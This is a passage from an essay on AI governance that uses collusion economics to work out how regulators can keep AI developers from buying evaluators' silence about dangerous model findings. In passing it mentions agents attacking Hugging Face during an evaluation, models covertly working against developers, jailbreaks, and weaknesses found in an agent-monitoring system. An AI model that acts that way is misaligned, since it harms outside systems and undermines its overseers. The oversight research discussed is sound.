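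This doesn't save the principal any money by itself, because if all five report and collect, the bill is still $150 million. The formula also holds only if all five found the problem. A developer doesn't have to pay off evaluators that missed it, so if just one found it, that evaluator's reward has to be $150 million again. If each has an independent 50% chance of finding the problem, all five find it about 3% of the time.

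Extra evaluators help more because some are honest. Suppose 95% of evaluators would refuse any bribe, each has a 50% chance of finding the problem, and all report on the same day without knowing each other's results. The developer will then pay less for one evaluator's silence, because another may expose the problem anyway.

| Other evaluators testing for the same danger | Chance that no honest one finds it | Reward needed |
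|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $150 million |
| 1 | 53% | $79 million |
| 2 | 28% | $41 million |
| 4 | 8% | $11 million |

With four other evaluators, the principal would pay at most $57 million even if all five earned rewards. An extra evaluation would cost perhaps only $600,000 for a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI. The evaluators have to report at the same time, because if the developer learns that the other four found nothing before the fifth has reported, the fifth can charge the full price for its silence.

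### Missing the same things

The table treats each evaluator's chance of finding a danger as independent of the others'. If half of all dangers instead showed up only with one evaluator's method, four extra evaluators would bring the reward down to about $81 million rather than $11 million.

Real evaluators share blind spots. Several teams attacked Fable 5 before launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around its safeguards. Shared methods may add to the problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways for outsiders to design their tests, and when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for outside assessors. Such guides probably improve the average test, but a mistake in one could affect every evaluator that follows it.

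Evaluators don't always look for the same problems. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the US and British government institutes had both tested its o3 model's hacking abilities, so at least two teams could have found the same problem. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements instead give four outside assessors different tasks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Most findings will therefore probably be known to only one of the four.

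### Setting two evaluators against each other

Paying five evaluators for the same finding is wasteful. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes a cheaper rule for two supervisors who both see the truth. If their reports agree, the principal pays no reward. If one reports the bad news and the other hides it, the principal rewards the first and punishes the second.

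With a stake of $300 million and k at 0.5, the developer can deliver at most $75 million to each of two evaluators. The table shows one evaluator's gain, in millions of dollars, if the reward and the punishment are both worth $80 million.

| | The other reports | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This one reports | 0 | +80 |
| This one stays silent | 75 − 80 = −5 | +75 |

Each earns more by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and the principal pays neither. They would earn more if both took the money, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each of two partners gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In Kofman and Lawarrée's version, where the recipient gets the full value of the bribe, the reward has to exceed half the stake and the punishment must be at least as large as the bribe.

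They then asked whether the principal could save money by sending a second supervisor only some of the time after the first reports nothing. If neither supervisor knows whether he is first or second, both can take a bribe. Even an unlimited punishment doesn't stop them, because when both accept, nobody exposes either one. If the second always knows his position, the agent can still bribe both. The second demands a bribe as large as the reward, but the first will settle for almost nothing, so the agent can afford the total.

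The solution is to tell the second supervisor his position only sometimes. A supervisor who knows he is second also knows that the first lied, so he is sure to get the reward if he reports. The agent can't tell which supervisors know their position, and can't afford to offer all of them a bribe as large as the reward. The first supervisor therefore risks exposure if he lies, and punishment starts to deter him.

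For AI, the regulator should send both evaluators every time. If it sends the second evaluator half the time, and tells that evaluator its position in half of those cases, then at k = 0.5 the reward must be above $120 million and the punishment must be worth about $330 million. Skipping half the second evaluations saves only about $300,000 per model.

A more serious problem is that Kofman and Lawarrée assume supervisors never miss anything, so one that stays silent about a flaw must be lying. Two honest AI evaluators will often disagree because one found a jailbreak and the other didn't, and a regulator can't fairly punish the second without proof that it hid something. If the regulator punishes nobody, an evaluator that expects its colleague to report has no reason to refuse a side payment.

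The scheme also fails if the evaluators collude with each other. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the principal must keep the two supervisors from communicating, and that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. They consider this manageable for a principal with a very large pool of supervisors, but AI evaluation has no such pool. If the evaluators bargain as a group, they act as a single evaluator, so n falls back to one.

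### Pay that the developer can't see

A developer that wants to buy an evaluator's silence has to know roughly what the evaluator would give up by accepting. The regulator could make that hard to estimate by drawing the evaluator's pay at random and telling only the evaluator the result. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) prove that this stops collusion completely in their model, at no cost on average to the principal (here, the regulator).

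Von Negenborn and Pollrich's example involves a company and its branch manager, but the same numbers work for a developer with a dangerous model. The evaluator's silence is worth 10 to the developer. The regulator picks one of three contracts at random, with equal probability. The developer and the evaluator must both report, and they pay a large penalty if their reports differ. The table shows what the regulator pays or charges them.

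| Secret contract | Both report the danger | Both report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developer +22, evaluator −11 | Developer +22, evaluator −11 |
| B | Developer −22, evaluator +11 | 0 for both |
| C | 0 for both | Developer −22, evaluator +11 |

If everyone tells the truth about the danger, both sides average zero. Now suppose the developer offers the evaluator 5 to report nothing:

- Under contract A, the evaluator accepts, because its pay is the same either way, and the developer ends up 5 ahead.
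- Under contract B, the evaluator refuses, because reporting is worth 11.
- Under contract C, the evaluator accepts eagerly, and the developer loses 17, because it owes the regulator 22.

The offer costs the developer an average of 4 across the three evaluators. An offer of 12 would persuade every evaluator, but it would cost the developer more than the 10 that silence is worth. No price works for the developer because the evaluators most willing to accept include the one whose silence triggers the charge.

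With a $300 million stake, this scheme would sometimes require the regulator to pay the developer $660 million and charge the evaluator $330 million. No AI regulator moves money to and from developers like this, and METR could never pay $330 million. Von Negenborn and Pollrich have a variant for supervisors who can't lose money, in which the principal offers incentive pay in only a few of the secret contracts. The average cost then shrinks towards zero, but someone still needs to have the money when one of those contracts comes up.

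In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) randomise only the monitor's pay, which suits AI better. In their model, an agent decides whether to commit a crime and can bribe a monitor to destroy the evidence. Suppose the regulator draws a secret reward for each evaluation, and the evaluator reports any offer it refuses, with each report costing the developer a further $300 million. The regulator could then set the reward at zero half the time and otherwise draw it from between zero and $150 million, with the probabilities chosen so that no single offer leaves the developer better off on average. The average reward would be about $46 million instead of $150 million.

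The regulator saves money only if a failed offer leaves the developer worse off than making no offer. Otherwise, the developer can start low and raise its offer until the evaluator accepts, and the regulator must again promise $150 million every time. Ortner and Chassang's agent risks punishment for a crime it chose to commit, but a developer with a dangerous model may have broken no law. The regulator would therefore have to punish the attempted bribe itself, and an evaluator would find it hard to prove that an offer of consulting work was a bribe.

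The evaluator must also be unable to show the developer its contract, or the two could agree on a bribe. Ortner and Chassang add that randomising pay isn't always best, because the result depends on what the two sides already don't know about each other. If a developer already can't tell which evaluators are honest, extra uncertainty may add little. *Making corruption harder*, the published version of their paper, offers a way to judge such changes from unverified reports alone, but there are so few AI evaluations that the data would build up slowly.

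Hiding the evaluators themselves may be easier. After a release, a regulator can pay for ordinary customer accounts and have testers use them, as shops do with mystery shoppers, and the developer won't know whom to pay. Before a release, the developer knows who is testing because it grants them access.

### Choosing and paying auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit regular pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed these rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to back-check some of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year they added a bonus for auditors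 whose readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, when about 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of the standard deviation across plants.

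This is probably the closest real test of the problem AI evaluation has, but it can't show which of the changes made auditors more honest. The plants under the new rules got randomly assigned auditors, central pay and back-checks together. The bonus came a year later, but for all of those plants at once, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of auditors getting used to back-checks. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

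The changes probably affect different terms of the condition. Random assignment and central pay lower k, because a plant can no longer offer its auditor next year's contract, and any other favour would be more conspicuous. Back-checks raise q. The bonus is a small R, and nobody tried to match it to what the plants stood to lose. The success suggests that most plants had been getting false reports for little more than ordinary repeat business.

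Duflo and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about everyday pressure on evaluators than about a $150 million offer. A central pool would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from rewarding a friendly evaluator with another contract, but not from hiring its staff or investing in it. Random assignment would also stop developers from seeking out corruptible evaluators. In the earlier example, the share of selected evaluators who are corruptible would fall from more than half to 5%.

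The pool would also be cheap. Forty evaluations a year at $600,000 each come to $24 million, about 0.02% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue. A levy could pay for that far more easily than for nine-figure rewards. Finding enough evaluators to choose from would be harder. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with pathogens, a developer can build relationships with all three.

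### People who can break the deal

A side deal lasts only as long as everybody who knows about it keeps quiet. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) studies a principal who rewards a supervisor for walking out of a deal and reporting it. The supervisor only partly knows the agent's secret and learns more while bargaining. An agent who expects the supervisor to report what it learns won't start bargaining, so the principal never has to pay the reward. Something similar could happen when an AI evaluator's finding is ambiguous, because a developer that offers money for silence reveals that it takes the problem seriously.

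A reward like this encourages blackmail, since the supervisor can threaten to report a deal that never took place. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose letting the agent report the threat, with rewards set so that the agent can't blackmail the supervisor in turn.

Competition authorities already use leniency against cartels by sparing the first member to confess. If a developer paid an evaluator to stay silent, leniency for confessing would cancel the evaluator's loss L but leave the developer's penalty F in place. This would give up little deterrence, because at these stakes L hardly affects whether the deal is worthwhile.

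Leniency would help most if the reward stayed available after a false report. Suppose an evaluator that hid a finding could still report it within two years, claim $150 million, and keep whatever the developer had paid it. The developer couldn't pay at once, because the evaluator would take the money and then report. It would have to hold the payment back for two years, and the evaluator would have to trust it for that long. The students in Bonn did build up that sort of trust. Confiscating the side payment would make it safer for the developer to pay early, which is the reason to let the evaluator keep both sums even though it looks unseemly.

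The developer's employees can also disclose the deal. If twenty of them knew about it and each had a 1% chance of talking, the chance of disclosure in the earlier example of six testers would rise from 22% to 36%. With the same penalties as before, that is more than enough to deter a deal when $300 million is at stake, but not nearly enough when the developer faces a cancelled flagship.

Those staff have to believe they can speak safely. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI fired in the autumn, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. METR has proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private, Reuters reports.

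Even a confidential tip can expose its source if the regulator acts on it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate against likely informers. If the principal intervenes only after a tip, each intervention reveals that somebody talked, and people stop sending tips. The principal therefore has to make interventions a less reliable sign of a tip. If a regulator orders two retests a year after tips and another ten at random, the chance that any given retest followed a tip is only one in six. The random retests also raise q by themselves.

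### Hiring for conviction

Some evaluators would refuse any offer because they care about what the models could do. In the condition, this concern works like an addition to the reward. An evaluator who would feel $150 million worse off for hiding a finding doesn't need a reward at the smaller stake. Most organisations in the field probably already hire partly for this concern, and doing so costs nothing.

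A regulator can't observe conviction, and everyone who applies for the job will claim to have it. The sacrifices people have made are better evidence than their claims. METR refuses developers' money, and thezvi takes Goodfire's reported refusal to sell itself to OpenAI as a sign of the company's motives. But a public refusal may also be good for business.

Personal sacrifice is a weak test of integrity at these stakes. Suppose a tester gives up $1 million a year for five years by working at a non-profit instead of a developer. If she expected a 5% chance of making a finding she could sell for $150 million, the $5 million sacrifice would be a reasonable investment, with an expected return of $7.5 million.

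Conviction can also work in the developer's favour. An evaluator who believes that access prevents disasters has an honourable reason to soften a report and keep the access. A developer could also offer something such people value, by promising to spend $100 million on safety research or to delay the next model. Such a promise wastes little and may not feel like a bribe to either side, so k could be close to one for exactly the people who would refuse cash. Strong views about the danger may also lead evaluators to exaggerate ambiguous findings. Conviction therefore works better as one hiring criterion than as a substitute for checking.

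### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. This changes several terms of the condition.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

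OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and pre-approves the researchers and models that Transluce may see. According to thezvi, Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, OpenAI could keep some findings private without paying anyone, by declining to confirm them.

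Embedding evaluators in an AI company improves detection, because people who can read training records and talk to engineers are more likely to notice that an earlier report, including one by another evaluator, left something out. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied on API access and on answers from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. By October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

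Six people can review only a limited amount. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the bank comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. US law also bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they supervised. Anthropic also chose METR itself, while banks don't choose their examiners.

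Months in the same office also give embedded evaluators and lab staff friendships, job prospects and a habit of trading small favours, which make it easier to reward silence without leaving a trace. To limit this, Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture, as Anthropic's business partner, doesn't obviously meet that standard. Clubic also reports that METR's team can't share its work with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people who could notice an omission and report it.

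The net effect depends on the stake. Suppose that embedding doubles the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% but also raises k from 0.5 to 0.8, and that the developer's penalty is $1 billion and the evaluator's loss $20 million. The reward needed falls from $83 million to $28 million for a month's delay, but rises from about $2.2 billion to about $3 billion for a cancelled flagship. If these guesses for q and k are roughly right, embedding helps most with ordinary findings and could do harm for the few that threaten a whole model.

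Rotating the evaluators every few months would keep k low, but each new team would have to rebuild some expertise. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, which would make a job offer a slower and less certain reward. Neither measure requires a law, but a developer that chooses its own evaluators can also stop inviting them.

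## Reducing what a single report is worth

A month's delay costs a developer about $300 million partly because a single report on one model determines whether the whole release goes ahead. If a regulator organised the decision so that each report mattered less, the stake would shrink, and so would the reward and the detection probability needed to prevent collusion. Laffont and Tirole recommend doing this and work out what it costs.

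### What Congress gives up

The monopoly in Laffont and Tirole's model gains from hiding low costs because Congress then pays it for effort that only a high-cost firm would need. A harder cost target increases that gain because each further cost cut takes more effort than the last.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that e units of effort cost a firm e²/2 and save 10e in production costs, and that a low-cost firm can meet any target with four fewer units of effort.

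| Effort target | Congress pays | Low-cost firm's rent (the stake) | Reward at k = 0.5 | Waste if the firm really has high costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

The efficient target is 10. Lowering it to 8 cuts the stake by a quarter and wastes only 2. Each further cut shrinks the stake by the same amount but wastes more, so Congress lowers the target only part of the way. Laffont and Tirole's Proposition 1 is that when the monopoly can bribe the agency, Congress sets an easier target than it otherwise would and pays a reward of kΔ on the smaller stake. In their full model, the monopoly also produces less and charges more.

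How much Congress eases the target depends on how often the agency finds proof, because the easier target applies only when the agency reports nothing, while Congress saves on the reward every time the agency brings proof. If p is the chance that the agency learns the truth, their formula implies that the threat of bribery multiplies the weight Congress puts on the rent by 1 + kp/(1 − p). At k = 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5 when the agency learns the truth nine times in ten and 1.5 when it does so half the time. At 5%, roughly the finding rate assumed for AI evaluations, it is 1.03, so Congress would barely ease the target.

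The comparison is loose because an AI regulator isn't setting cost targets, but the regulator faces the same problem of proportion. A rule that slows every release burdens nineteen harmless models to save on one reward, so the burden on each must be very small.

### Ten decisions of $30 million

A regulator could divide a release into steps and review the model before each one. The developer might release the model first to a few vetted partners, then to larger groups of customers, and finally to the general public. If a $300 million decision becomes ten $30 million decisions, kΔ falls from $150 million to $15 million per step.

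The tenfold cut in the reward does not work if the same evaluator reviews all ten steps. Suppose the evaluator finds the danger at the first step. If the regulator pays $15 million for the finding whenever it arrives, the evaluator loses nothing by waiting, so the developer can buy a delay at each step for almost nothing, and the finding comes out only after nine-tenths of the release has happened. If the regulator instead refuses to pay for a finding the evaluator has withheld, an evaluator that stays silent once has no reason to speak later, so buying its silence once protects the whole $300 million. Either way, the reward for reporting at the first step has to be $150 million again.

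Using a new evaluator at each step solves this to the extent that the new evaluator can find the danger on its own. In the table, later evaluators report whatever they find, and the first one never reports anything.

| Chance that each new evaluator finds the danger | Value of silence at the first step | Reward needed at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 million | $15 million |
| 50% | $60 million | $30 million |
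| 20% | $134 million | $67 million |
| 0% | $300 million | $150 million |

The principal saves little money overall. At a 5% finding rate, cutting the reward from $150 million to $30 million saves an average of $6 million per model, but nine extra evaluations at $600,000 each cost $5.4 million. The main gain is that the principal needs a much smaller fund to back its promise.

Real releases also don't divide into steps of equal value. A few dozen vetted partners bring in much less money than the general public, so most of the stake is in the last steps unless the regulator limits how many customers the developer can add at each one.

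Ten reviews also give a developer and an evaluator more chances to learn to trust each other, as the pairs in the Bonn experiment did. Staging makes an unenforceable deal safer for them too, because they can trade a tenth of the money for a tenth of the silence at each step, and neither has much to lose if the other cheats. Changing evaluators at every step prevents this, but the field is small and its members often miss the same things.

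### When the first step is the dangerous one

Steps ordered by revenue aren't necessarily ordered by danger. Fifty customers bring in little money, but one of them could start an epidemic.

Some releases can be reversed. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts that Anthropic withdrew Fable days after launch, which it could do because customers reach the model through its servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back, and no one can take back a recipe that a hosted model has already given out. For dangers like these, nearly all the harm comes from the first step, and the reward at that step should reflect it even though the developer's stake is small.

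A model can also be dangerous before any customer has access to it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to outsiders. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It says it relies most on containment during the research stage because it is least sure of a model's behaviour then. This starts staged release before launch, though OpenAI's own people decide whether a model may advance.

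Some evidence suggests that staged deployment reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. No evaluator could have sold silence about those failures beforehand, because nobody knew about them. But whenever a stage produces a new finding, there is a new opportunity to hide it.

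### Making the developer prove its case

If a regulator blocks every release by default, as in the shutdown case, the developer gains nothing when an evaluator reports nothing. The developer needs a favourable report instead, so the protection depends on how hard such a report is to fake.

The usual form of such a report is a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.) OpenAI called full safety cases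 an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring new complexity.

OpenAI had already tried something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It didn't require proof that the run was dangerous before delaying it.

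### Nineteen clean results and a missing one

The difficult case for this approach is an evaluator that withholds a result without lying. Suppose it runs twenty tests. Nineteen show no problem, but in the twentieth the model helps an amateur make a pathogen. If the evaluator submits only the nineteen clean transcripts, all of them genuine, a regulator can check every page and find nothing wrong.

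Reversing the default makes an empty report worthless to the developer, but an incomplete one keeps its full value. The regulator would block the release if it saw the missing transcript, and allows it otherwise. Omitting the transcript is therefore worth the full $300 million to the developer, and the reward has to be $150 million again.

The regulator can solve part of this by agreeing on the list of tests in advance and treating a missing result as a failure. If the list has twenty tests, an evaluator can't submit only nineteen transcripts. It would have to fake the twentieth, which the regulator could expose by running the test itself. The list also has to specify the number of attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten tries, an evaluator that wants a clean result can probably get one by trying again.

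Agreed lists don't cover open-ended attacks, in which testers try whatever occurs to them. AISI's experts found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak this way, and if they had left it out of their report, a regulator with a list of planned tests wouldn't have known that anything was missing. The best protection is a complete record that neither the developer nor the evaluator can edit. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agent transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a record on the developer's servers protects against a dishonest evaluator only if somebody other than the developer can read it.

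Omitting evidence matters most when the claim is that something never happened. According to thezvi, one of the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. One bad transcript would disprove that claim, even if ten thousand others were clean. Apollo has to list the questions it couldn't assess, and it may explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. Those terms reveal the gaps Apollo admits to, but they don't help if an evaluator has seen a bad transcript and doesn't report it.

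OpenAI's guidelines contain some useful safeguards against this. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and the company prepares to pause the run if new facts undermine it. A dissenter who sees the raw record might notice a missing transcript, and a developer would have one more person to keep quiet. But everyone involved except the auditors works for OpenAI, so these safeguards protect better against a careless team than against a company that wants the finding hidden.

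In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that a single layer of management doesn't hold them all. He doubts that following the whole list would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about any approach that depends on listing the risks.

### How far the burden has moved

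No American or European law yet makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, so they don't apply to release either. OpenAI also decides whether its own argument is good enough.

In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only once OpenAI has classified the model as dangerous. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

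An evaluator's finding could move a model into the High category. If the evaluator stayed silent, the model would remain below High, where OpenAI has to prove much less. The reversed default therefore removes the value of silence only if it applies to every frontier model, not just those already found to be dangerous.

Existing law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model that summarises its risk assessment and describes the role of any outside evaluator, but nobody has to approve the report. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. TensorFeed, a minor news site, describes the new framework as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's safety policy.

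The US government did not formally adopt licensing. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that a draft executive order in May offered a voluntary window of up to 90 days for sharing models before release and expressly ruled out licensing and preclearance. That draft was never signed, and the order that Trump signed in June was also voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the June order became a licensing system in practice once the government had pulled Fable and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Its author, a former White House staffer, complains that no one knew what a developer had to show, so every request for a broad release would be refused. Without a published standard, a reversed default deters paid silence mostly because no report can get a model released.

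In late November OpenAI proposed something closer to a general rule. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes shared safety standards for the industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems that pass agreed capability thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

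### Thresholds fixed in advance

Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's *discretion* by how much the final decision depends on its report. They find that Congress should give the agency less discretion when interest groups are better organised. Their most extreme example is the monopoly where customers who are more expensive to serve would pay for a lie about which group is cheaper. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to set the same price for everyone, which loses a little efficiency but ensures that nobody gains from a lie.

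Something similar could work for release dates. Suppose every frontier model had to wait a month between its evaluation and its release, whatever the evaluator reported. A finding that the developer could fix within the month would no longer delay the release, so the developer would pay no more to hide it than the fix would cost. A month would have covered the 18 days for which Anthropic suspended Fable. The rule wouldn't help with dangers that take longer to fix, but it would give developers less reason to hide the common ones.

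Suppose a threshold rule requires certain safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on an agreed test. The evaluator's opinion then no longer matters, so a developer would have to bribe it to falsify the score. A published rule also makes cheating easier to prove, because an outsider who measures 75% where the evaluator reported 55% has evidence to show a court. Laffont and Tirole make a related point in a 1989 companion paper, in which consumers act as watchdogs over a regulator and ask judges to overturn its decision if they can prove that it favoured the firm. Limiting the regulator's powers can be worthwhile when nobody trusts it fully, even though an honest regulator would do better without those limits.

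But a sharp threshold makes results near the line very valuable. If a result of 61% means a month's delay and 59% means none, a two-point difference is worth $300 million. Under a sliding rule that added a week of delay for every five points, hiding a result worth five points would save about $70 million, and the reward would be about $35 million.

Thresholds also shift the pressure to whoever sets them. A developer that can't buy a score can legally lobby for a higher threshold or an easier test. When it lobbies, the developer doesn't know which models the rule will delay. If the rule has a 5% chance of delaying any given release, relaxing it is worth about $15 million per release to a developer with $300 million at stake. Across forty releases a year, that comes to $600 million for the industry.

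Company frameworks are especially exposed because the company writes the rule it has to obey. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its rulebook just as its models approached the Critical cyber threshold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was tightening its security at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that it wanted a weaker rule. A clause quoted by AiNews is more worrying because it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is also when a delay would cost OpenAI the most.

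Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that early safety frameworks set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification and needed ways to hold developers accountable when they classified a dangerous model too low. OpenAI's new proposal would rely partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. An evaluator can't sell a favorable result when only the developer can calculate the number, but the public isn't protected either.

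David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in the autumn, thinks that specific rules and new laws aren't enough and that the companies' culture has to change. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that people determined to game a rule will manage it. When a model release is worth billions, someone will usually have a reason to game the rules.

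### Harmless models wait too

Stages, proof and fixed waiting periods delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. At $290 million a month, each day of delay costs a developer nearly $10 million in revenue. The average reward for a $300 million stake was $7.5 million per evaluation, so delaying every release by one day costs developers more than the rewards would cost the principal. For a successful flagship earning an extra $29 million a day, the average reward of $125 million equals a little over four days of those earnings.

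The comparison makes delays look somewhat worse than they are. Part of the lost revenue goes to rivals, and customers can keep using an older model, so the public probably loses less than the developer. A delay also gives testers more time, and many evaluators currently get about a week. If nobody will pay the rewards, the alternative to a delay is that the finding stays hidden.

Developers could reduce the cost of the waiting period by handing over models earlier, for example a month before the planned release, so that the wait overlaps with launch preparations. The evaluator would then be testing an unfinished version and would need to check it again after any large change. Small developers would find this hardest, since one late product can use up their money.

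Broad safety rules can hold up work that nobody suspects. In August OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra or cyber models, and a significant number of projects stayed paused until it could move them to secure systems. It moved safety research first, which limited the damage.

A developer loses more by waiting when its rivals don't wait, because customers may leave for them. OpenAI cites the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. A common waiting period would remove much of that disadvantage for harmless models, but not for a model with an adverse finding, because its rivals would go on sale at the end of the month and it wouldn't.
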